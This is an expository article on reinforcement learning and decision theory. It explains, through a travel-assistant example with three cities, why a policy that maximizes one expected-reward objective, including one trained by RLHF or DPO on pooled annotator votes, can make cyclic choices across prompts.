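# Why maximizing one expected-reward objective need not give a policy consistent preferences over outcomes

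## The training objective, the policy and what counts as a preference

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of AI assistants apply it to language models, which are programs that generate text, after the models have learned to predict text from a large body of writing. The scores may depend on correct arithmetic in one case and courtesy in another, but the training procedure adjusts the model to raise a single average of all the scores.

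Suppose a developer trains a travel assistant to maximize a single score. One customer asks it to choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok for a week's holiday, another between Bangkok and Cardiff, and another between Cardiff and Amsterdam. None of them gives any other details, and the assistant recommends one city each time. Whether training on a single score guarantees that the three recommendations fit a single ranking of the cities depends on what the score measures and on what it means for choices to fit a ranking. This section takes its terms for the score from reinforcement learning and its terms for the ranking from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

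### The score

A prompt, x, is the input the assistant receives before it acts, including the customer's question, any instructions from the developer, and the options on offer and their wording. Researchers also call it the context. A response, y, is the complete text the assistant produces. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability π(y | x) of each response y after each prompt x. A language model is a policy because it generates text by sampling, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

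The reward r(x, y) is the number that training assigns to response y given prompt x. For a mathematics problem, it may come from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Where nobody can write such a program, developers often use human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher number to the response they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer, from another model, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The reward takes the prompt as an input because the same answer would be a poor response to most other questions.

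The training objective is the policy's expected reward, which Liu and colleagues write in the following form (the name J is standard in the field):

J(π) = E_{x∼ρ} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

Here ρ is how often each prompt comes up in training, and E is an expectation, an average weighted by probability. The inner expectation averages the reward over the responses that π might give to one prompt, and the outer expectation averages the results over prompts. Suppose half of the travel assistant's prompts offer Amsterdam and Bangkok, a quarter offer Bangkok and Cardiff, and a quarter offer Cardiff and Amsterdam. If its responses to these prompts earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, then J = ½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.65. J is defined for the policy as a whole, not for individual recommendations or cities.

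A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Actual training only approaches an optimal policy, and developers often deliberately limit how far the policy moves by subtracting a KL penalty from the objective. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

### One choice per prompt

In most of reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, gives the example of a thermostat set to keep a room at 70°F. Switching on the heater warms the room, which changes the next reading. The objective is a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The standard way of training a chat assistant is simpler. The developer draws a prompt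 from a dataset, the model responds, the response is given a reward, and the episode ends. The response has no effect on which prompt comes next.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it is not obvious that the whole text should count as one action. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, justify treating it as one because the reward typically arrives only after the model has finished and so applies to the text as a whole. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, give the more formal reason that the transitions between steps are deterministic. After ten tokens, the situation is the prompt plus those ten tokens. The list of tokens therefore records everything that has happened, and choosing them one by one is equivalent to choosing the whole list. Treating the text as one action makes the set of possible actions very large,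 and it grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Researchers call a problem of this shape a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler sees a signal, the context, and then pulls one of several arms whose average payouts depend on that context. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is the context, giving a response is pulling an arm, and the reward is the payout. The objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so the best policy gives each prompt the response with the highest average reward.

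This description is close enough to practice to be used to train a model. Xie and colleagues trained three small language models on mathematics problems, using one response per problem, the raw 0-or-1 reward and batches of thirty-two problems. On grade-school problems outside the training set, the share the models solved at the first attempt rose from 2% or less to between 45% and 60%. On a harder set, the gains were smaller and one model did not improve.

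The description fits less well when a model works as an agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training that ends after one response with training in which the model searches the web or runs a program, receives the result and acts again. In the second kind, the result may be unpredictable, and the objective is a discounted sum of rewards over the whole episode. An episode can still be treated as a single choice if y stands for a complete plan, covering what to do after every possible result, and r(x, y) for the plan's expected total reward. This is mathematically sound as long as one episode does not affect the next, though there are too many possible plans to list.

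### Outcomes, menus and frames

An outcome is what a response brings about, described without mentioning the prompt, such as "the customer spends a week in Cardiff". Different responses can have the same outcome. The assistant might recommend Cardiff in one line or in four paragraphs, and a customer who follows the advice spends the week there either way. The probability that the assistant sends a customer to Cardiff is therefore the sum of π(y | x) over all responses y that have this effect. Rad and colleagues make a similar simplification when they group the many texts a model might write for one problem into a few "reasoning modes" and add up the probabilities within each, though they group texts by method of solution rather than by consequence.

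However, training assigns rewards to responses. Two responses with the same outcome can earn different rewards, for instance because one is rude, and the formula for J has no term for outcomes. An observer would have to infer any preference among cities from the policy's behaviour.

To look for a preference, the observer needs to know what the assistant could have chosen. The menu is the set of outcomes among which a prompt lets the policy choose, here a pair of cities. A frame is a feature of the prompt, such as wording or order, that changes neither the menu nor the outcomes. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice problem by the same two parts, a set of alternatives A and a frame f. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot, an online shop's default option, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue.

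*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) reports an experiment in which framing strongly affected people's choices. Around 4,000 participants chose between two roulette wheels, each described by a table of colours, chances and payouts, and 51% chose the first. Another version of the question split one colour of each wheel into two colours with the same payout. This left the gambles unchanged but made it easy to see that the second wheel was at least as good on every colour, and 93% chose the second wheel.

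A prompt can contain more than a menu and a frame, because Salant and Rubinstein exclude from the frame any information that matters to a sensible assessment of the options. In their matchmaker example, matching a man to one woman is a different outcome from matching him to another, so the woman's identity is not part of the frame. Likewise, a week in Bangkok is a different outcome for a customer who tells the travel assistant that she cannot stand heat, so her remark is not part of the frame either. The three customers in the opening example gave no such information.

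### Rankings and cycles

A ranking orders outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties. It must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are tied. It must also be transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A policy has consistent preferences over outcomes if one ranking, the same for every prompt, accounts for all its choices. Osborne and Rubinstein also require the chosen option to be the only best one on the menu. Without this requirement, a ranking that ties all outcomes would account for any behaviour.

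The travel assistant can answer its three questions in eight ways. Six fit a ranking, one for each possible order of the three cities. The other two are cycles. In one, the assistant recommends Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam; in the other, it reverses all three answers. No ranking fits a cycle, because each city would have to rank above itself. If a fourth customer asks about all three cities at once, there are 24 possible patterns of answers, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that still only six fit a ranking.

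"Preference" here means a pattern in choices and does not imply that the assistant wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, while many economists identify preferences with the choices themselves. On the economists' reading, preferences are automatically complete, because an agent that must answer will always pick something, but they can still fail to be transitive. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays fees to end up with what it had at the start.

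### Utility and gambles

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so comparing their averages isn't meaningful. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so an even chance of either outcome looks better in the first pair. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

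For averages of utilities to be meaningful, the utilities must reflect the strength of preferences as well as their order. Strength is usually measured with gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and adjusting the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1). Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1.

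This procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found out when that assumption holds. Their theorem rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences over gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
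- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it also finds a lottery between B and C at least as good as one between A and C with the same chances, whatever C may be.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

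The last two axioms, continuity and independence, have critics. Continuity seems to imply that a person would accept some chance of death for ten dollars, but people do take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a banknote. The economist Maurice Allais published a stronger objection, to independence, in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw among 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. Only the part common to both options has changed, so independence rules out the switch and no utility function fits both choices. There is still disagreement over whether the choices or the axiom should be revised.

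### Ranking policies and ranking outcomes

Expected utility and J(π) are both probability-weighted averages, but a policy that maximizes J need not be an agent of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Their utility function takes only an outcome as input, while the reward function takes a prompt and a response. Their theorem also derives utilities from preferences that already satisfy the axioms, whereas training starts with rewards.

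Research on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximizing expected cumulative reward can capture every goal, also starts from preferences. The main theorem of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. A reward function is suitable if ranking whole agents by expected reward gives the same order as the preferences. Ranking agents this way does not by itself rank the options an agent chooses between.

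The travel assistant therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the training objective ranks policies consistently, which means that it ranks any two versions of the assistant one above the other or as tied, and that the ranking contains no cycles. The second is whether the top-ranked version would itself rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff consistently when the three customers ask.

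## Why the best policy is found one prompt at a time

When training is a contextual bandit, the version of the travel assistant that maximizes J gives a highest-reward response to every prompt. So a developer could find the best answer to each prompt separately, in any order, without ranking the cities. The rewards alone determine whether those answers fit a ranking.

### Splitting the objective

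The proof rests on one assumption, that the policy may answer each prompt freely. This means that a developer could change its answer to one prompt and leave all its other answers as they were. With sums in place of the nested averages, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) V_x(π), where V_x(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

V_x(π) is the average reward that the policy earns on prompt x. The argument then takes five steps.

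1. V_x(π) contains the policy's response probabilities for prompt x and for no other prompt. Changing the answer to one prompt therefore changes one term of J.
2. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. If m(x) is the highest reward available on prompt x, then V_x(π) ≤ m(x). The two are equal exactly when the policy gives all its probability to responses that earn m(x).
3. The frequencies ρ(x) are never negative, so multiplying by them and adding up gives J(π) ≤ Σ_x ρ(x) m(x). No policy can score above this ceiling.
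4. A policy that picks a highest-reward response on every prompt reaches the ceiling. Such a policy exists, because the policy may answer each prompt freely, and so it is optimal.
5. Any other policy falls short of the ceiling by Σ_x ρ(x) [m(x) − V_x(π)]. None of these terms is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every term is zero. Every optimal policy therefore picks a highest-reward response on every prompt with a positive frequency.

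The assistant with J = 0.65 earned an average of 0.4 on the prompt offering Cardiff and Amsterdam, which made up a quarter of all prompts. A new answer that earns 0.9 there adds ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125 to J, whatever the assistant recommends on the other prompts. The best answer to one prompt therefore doesn't depend on the policy's answers to the others, a property decision theorists call separability. A prompt's frequency affects how much a poor answer lowers J, but not which answer is best.

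Statisticians use the same argument for prediction. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The way to make the fewest mistakes is to consider each number of rings separately and guess the sex that is more common among snails with that number. In the example, the best guess is male up to eight rings and female from nine. The guesses follow a single threshold only because of how rings are distributed among the snails. If males were more common at seven and nine rings and females at eight, the best guesses would alternate.

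For inputs that vary continuously, the result is called the interchangeability principle, because averaging and optimizing can be done in either order. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives a precise form of the assumption that answers can be chosen freely. If a permitted function's outputs on any subset of the inputs are replaced with those of any bounded function, the result must also be a permitted function. Under this assumption, a function has the best possible average if and only if it is optimal at every input outside a set of probability zero.

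### A reward that produces a cycle

Suppose the three holiday questions are equally likely. Recommending Amsterdam earns 1 when the choice is between Amsterdam and Bangkok, recommending Bangkok earns 1 when it is between Bangkok and Cardiff, and recommending Cardiff earns 1 when it is between Cardiff and Amsterdam. All other recommendations earn 0. Such a reward could arise if three groups of raters with different tastes each scored the answers to a different question.

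The table gives the score of each of the eight possible patterns of answers.

| Amsterdam or Bangkok | Bangkok or Cardiff | Cardiff or Amsterdam | Ranking, best first | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | none (cycle) | 1 |
| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 2/3 |
| Amsterdam | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok | 2/3 |
| Bangkok | Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam | 2/3 |
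| Amsterdam | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | 1/3 |
| Bangkok | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | 1/3 |
| Bangkok | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | 1/3 |
| Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam | none (cycle) | 0 |

The only optimal policy is cyclic. A policy that follows a consistent ranking misses at least one of the three rewards, so it can earn at most two-thirds of the attainable reward.

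A language model samples its answers, so a standard looser than a single ranking may seem more appropriate. Under a looser standard, the policy draws one of the six rankings at random before each answer, with fixed probabilities, and follows it. The policy still cannot score above 2/3, because its score is a weighted average of the six rankings' scores, none of which is higher than that.

Economists know this kind of policy as a random utility model. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, give the general form of the limit. If P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A when the choice is between A and B, then any such model satisfies

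1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2

In the holiday example, J is one third of this sum, so it must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Hess and colleagues add that, for up to five options, if the pairwise probabilities satisfy the condition for every three options, some mixture of rankings produces them. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, test language models with an equivalent inequality. They can calculate a model's choice probabilities from its output probabilities, whereas a psychologist has to estimate a person's from repeated trials.

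A mixture of rankings can still look cyclic. Suppose the assistant draws equally often from the three rankings that score 2/3. It then recommends Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam, each two times out of three. An observer who recorded only the most frequent answers would see a cycle, although each answer came from a ranking. This policy also scores 2/3, and giving the cyclic answers every time would raise its score to 1.

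How much expected reward a policy loses by following a ranking depends on the rewards and the prompt frequencies. Reversing any one answer turns the cycle into a ranking and lowers expected reward by the prompt's frequency times the difference in reward between its two cities. The best ranking therefore reverses the answer for which this product is smallest. If the three prompts had frequencies of ½, ¼ and ¼, the best ranking would score ¾. If they were equally likely but Cardiff's reward were only 0.01 higher than Amsterdam's on the prompt that offers both, the best ranking would lose about 0.003. A loss that small might make no practical difference to training, but the optimal policy would still be cyclic.

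### One menu in two frames

Two outcomes are enough to produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose every customer asks the assistant to choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok, and the requests differ only in which city comes first. Seventy percent of customers mention Amsterdam first (frame 1) and thirty percent mention Bangkok first (frame 2). The raters tend to like whichever city comes first, so Amsterdam gets a reward of 1 in frame 1, Bangkok gets 1 in frame 2, and the other city gets 0 in each.

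A policy that recommends the city mentioned first scores 1. No single ranking of the cities explains its choices, because the ranking would have to put Amsterdam above Bangkok in one frame and below it in the other.

A frame-blind policy recommends Amsterdam with the same probability, q, in both frames. Its score is

J = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q = 1, so the best frame-blind policy recommends Amsterdam to everyone and scores 0.7. Setting q to 0.7, to match how often Amsterdam is the rewarded city, gives only 0.58.

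When a policy must give the same answer to several prompts, the best answer depends on how common each prompt is, so separability no longer holds. If the share of customers who mention Amsterdam first fell to 40%, the best frame-blind policy would switch to recommending Bangkok to everyone, including the customers who still mention Amsterdam first. The best unrestricted policy would stay the same.

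### Prompts and responses that J leaves open

The fifth step of the proof applies only to prompts with positive frequency. If ρ(x) is zero, the term for x is zero whatever the policy does, so an optimal policy may give any answer to x.

Optimizing each prompt separately can produce a cycle even when the rewards fit a ranking perfectly. Suppose training includes only two choices, one between Amsterdam and Bangkok, where Amsterdam earns 1, and one between Bangkok and Cardiff, where Bangkok earns 1. An optimal policy chooses Amsterdam over Bangkok and Bangkok over Cardiff. Transitivity requires it to choose Amsterdam over Cardiff. But no training prompt offers those two cities together, so a policy that chooses Cardiff has the same expected reward J as one that chooses Amsterdam.

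The objective constrains answers to rare prompts almost as little as answers to prompts that never occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the answer to a prompt that comes up once in a million changes J by at most one millionth. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* similarly notes that a prediction rule can be wrong throughout a very improbable region and still perform nearly optimally on average.

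Ties also leave the policy's choice open on common prompts. If two responses both earn the highest reward on a prompt, a policy can give either one, or alternate, without lowering its expected reward. Suppose the developer scores the travel assistant only on courtesy. Every polite recommendation then earns the same reward, whichever city it names. All eight patterns in the table, including both cycles, score equally well, so the objective allows inconsistent preferences but doesn't require them.

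Ties are common when a program marks answers as 1 or 0, since every correct answer earns the same reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, every difference from the average is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 mathematics problems on which a small model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates and the reward had no influence on them. In theory, the penalty also settles ties separately for each prompt. *EXACT* (2026) proves that, for any fixed prompt, the penalized optimum is unique and keeps tied responses in the proportions they had in the reference policy.

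### Policies that cannot tell prompts apart

The assumption that a policy can answer each prompt freely is an idealization. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) gives the prompt-by-prompt solution on the condition that the class of policies is "sufficiently expressive". A language model produces all its answers from one set of parameters, so changing one answer usually changes others. Gao and colleagues note that when there are many prompts and responses, a trained model is no longer guaranteed to match the ideal solution for all of them.

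Research on human decision-making offers an exact account of what one kind of limit does. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) measure how strongly a policy's choices depend on the situation by the average number of bits of information that a choice carries about the situation. A policy that always does the same thing scores zero bits. When there is an upper limit on this quantity, the best policy has the form

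π*(a | s) ∝ P*(a) × exp[β Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and Q(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. P*(a) is how often the policy takes action a across all situations, and β is a number that grows as the limit loosens. Without a limit, the best policy takes the most rewarding action in each situation, as in the proof above. Adding the limit makes the best choice in each situation depend on the choices in all the others, through P*(a).

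Under the formula, the best policy gradually becomes less sensitive to the frame as its capacity falls. The policy that scores 1 needs about 0.88 bits per prompt. If the limit is 0.41 bits, the best attainable score is 0.9, and the policy gives the rewarded answer about 96% of the time in the common frame but only 75% of the time in the rare one. At zero bits it recommends Amsterdam to everyone and scores 0.7. Limited capacity therefore makes this policy more consistent, but most of the lost reward comes from customers in the rarer frame. Liu and Gershman cite evidence that people's responses in different contexts also become more alike under mental load.

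These numbers do not carry over directly to language models, which are not limited to a fixed number of bits per answer. Limited capacity also does not always favour a ranking, because its effect depends on which distinctions the policy can still make. Suppose the three customers in the cycle example name the cities in the order of the table's column headings: Amsterdam or Bangkok, Bangkok or Cardiff, Cardiff or Amsterdam. The rule "recommend the city mentioned first" then produces the cycle and scores 1. This rule is at least as simple as a ranking, and a policy that could follow it but remember nothing about individual cities would be cyclic.

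### Rewards that link prompts

The proof also fails if the reward for one answer depends on the answers to other prompts. The term for one prompt then contains the policy's probabilities for another, so the first step no longer holds.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models with a reward of this kind. They were concerned that models answering multiple-choice questions, or judging which of two texts is better, often change their answer when the options are reordered. They argue that standard GRPO treats the reordered versions of a question as unrelated prompts, so it does not systematically penalize a model for being right in one order and wrong in another. Their method presents each question in several orders and adds a consistency term to the reward for correctness. With two options, the model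 answers in both orders, and each answer gets a bonus if the two choices match and an equal penalty if they differ. With four options, the model answers in five orders, and each answer gets the bonus if it matches the single most common choice across them and the penalty otherwise.

The best answer in one order now depends on what the model does in the others, so choosing answers separately for each prompt cannot find the best policy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) also links prompts, by rewarding similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. For open-ended questions with no single correct answer, its reward can leave out accuracy.

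Zheng and colleagues set out to correct a different problem from the one in the two-frame example. In their training questions, the correct option stays the same when the options are reordered. Rewarding correctness therefore makes the same answer best in every order, and a policy that was optimal in every order would be consistent without any bonus. A model trained on that reward can be inconsistent only if it has not reached the optimum.

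### Training that stops short

The proof describes the best policy, but training may end well before reaching it. One reason is that a model learns from differences in reward among the responses it produces. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that when those rewards vary little for a prompt, the expected adjustment from that prompt is close to zero, even if the rewards are all poor and a much better response exists.

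For rewards of 0 and 1, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance that all K responses in a group fail as (1 − p)^K, where each response is sampled independently and succeeds with probability p. With p = 0.1 and K = 16, this is about 0.185, so nearly one group in five contains no success to learn from. With p = 0.2 and the same K, it falls to about 0.028.

In the two-frame example, suppose the assistant starts training with a strong leaning towards Amsterdam and recommends Bangkok only 1% of the time, even when the customer mentions Bangkok first. With sixteen samples per group, about 85% of the groups in that frame would contain no recommendation of Bangkok and would give no reward signal. If training ended early, the assistant might still recommend Amsterdam in both frames. It would look consistent but score about 0.7 when it could have scored 1.

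A lack of usable samples does not explain every case of slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often prompts contributed to GRPO training with eight responses per prompt. Slow prompts, those on which the model improved slowly, contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. However, all 156 slow prompts analyzed contributed at least once across five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

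## How rewards that differ between prompts arise in training

On questions of taste, developers rarely write the reward themselves. A reward model learns it from people's comparisons. Even when each person has a consistent ranking, the combined comparisons can favour Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff and Cardiff over Amsterdam, a cycle that no developer is likely to write into a reward.

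### Fitting a reward to comparisons

To turn the picks of annotators, the people who compare the responses, into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a pick depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts an even split among annotators. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of them pick y₁, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes this as minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. If a share p of annotators pick y₁ over y₂, the best-fitting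 difference in reward is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the data contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts. A sufficiently flexible reward model can therefore fit each prompt's comparisons independently of the others.

### Three consistent annotators, one cyclic reward

Suppose three annotators judge the travel assistant's recommendations. The first ranks the cities Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. The second ranks them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam, and the third Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok. Each answers all three questions honestly.

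| Cities on offer | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam or Bangkok | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, 2 to 1 |
| Bangkok or Cardiff | Bangkok | Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok, 2 to 1 |
| Cardiff or Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff, 2 to 1 |

The majorities form the same cycle as the reward in the previous section. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, call this the Condorcet paradox.

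Because the reward model's input includes which two cities are on offer, it can give each of the three prompts its own pair of rewards. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a reward difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The best fit therefore puts Amsterdam 0.693 above Bangkok on the first prompt, Bangkok 0.693 above Cardiff on the second, and Cardiff 0.693 above Amsterdam on the third. These rewards reproduce the votes exactly, and a policy that maximizes them chooses in a cycle.

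A model that gave each city one score, whatever the prompt, could not fit the votes. The three score differences around the loop would each have to be 0.693, for a total of 2.08, but differences between fixed scores around a loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit is a three-way tie, since each city wins three of its six votes. The model then predicts an even split on every question, with an average loss of 0.693 per vote, compared with 0.637 for the model that takes the prompt into account. If annotators had judged one pair more often than the others, the fitted scores would differ, but they would still put the cities in a ranking.

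Much of the research on cyclic preferences deals with a slightly different case, in which all the competing responses answer one prompt. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same two-thirds majorities for three responses to a single prompt and conclude that no reward can fit all three majorities. More generally, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no vote is tied, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. If a customer simply asked the travel assistant where to go, the competing responses would all answer one prompt, and the reward model could not reproduce the cycle. It can do so only when the three pairs come up in different prompts.

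Dong and colleagues also study how the detail in a reward model's internal representation affects its fit. A coarse representation causes errors by merging responses that annotators can tell apart. A finer one separates them but exposes cycles among responses to the same prompt, which no reward can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the error from merging fell as the representation grew, the error from cycles rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. In the holiday example, however, detail about the prompt improves the fit, because a representation that includes which cities are on offer lets the reward fit the cycle.

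### How common such votes are

If three annotators each pick one of the six rankings at random, they produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated a large population by drawing at random the share that holds each ranking, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

The same paper proves that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n increases. The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently and that no response is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as another. The second assumption is doubtful for all possible texts, because most are nonsense that every annotator would reject, but it is more plausible for competent answers to a question of taste.

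Assuming that each annotator has a consistent ranking is also an idealization. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people's own preferences form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. One annotator might choose Amsterdam over Bangkok for the shorter flight, Bangkok over Cardiff for the weather, and Cardiff over Amsterdam for the price. This person's three votes would match the majorities in the table.

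### How a small majority becomes a near-certain choice

A reward difference of 0.693 reflects a modest majority. How firmly the trained policy follows it depends on the KL penalty, whose weight researchers write as β. For one prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference policy. Because both the reward and the penalty are averages over prompts, each prompt still has its own separate optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as follows.

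1. Define Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), and let π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities π*(y | x) add up to 1, so π* is a policy.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x).
3. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β ln Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y | x) ln( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ).
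4. The sum in the last expression is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). The odds of response y₁ over y₂ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

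Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. If the reference policy recommends the two cities in each question equally often, the odds in favour of the majority's choice are exp(0.693 / 0.1) = 2¹⁰, or 1024 to 1. When asked all three questions, the assistant gives all three cyclic answers 99.7% of the time, although a third of the annotators disagreed with each one.

With β = 1, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the assistant would reproduce the annotators' votes. The probabilities of its three cyclic answers would add up to 2, the maximum for a mixture of rankings. Any smaller β raises the total above 2. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarizing text, the odds are 4 to 1 and the total is 2.4. Optimization thus turns the pooled votes of three consistent people into behaviour that no mixture of consistent people could produce.

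A strongly biased reference policy can prevent this. If it recommended Amsterdam over Cardiff at odds of 2000 to 1, the penalized optimum would still recommend Amsterdam about two-thirds of the time, and the assistant's most frequent answers would fit a ranking.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula to train language models without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), expresses the difference in reward using the policy's own probabilities and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The same votes on the three holiday prompts lead to the same optimum with or without a separate reward model, so DPO does not remove the cycle.

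### Levels and orderings

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't fully determine the reward. Suppose that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues prove that r′ and r give the same comparison probabilities and the same optimal policy under the penalized objective. In the Bradley–Terry formula, f(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the formula for the optimal policy, f(x) multiplies every term by exp(f(x) / β), and dividing by Z(x) removes this factor.

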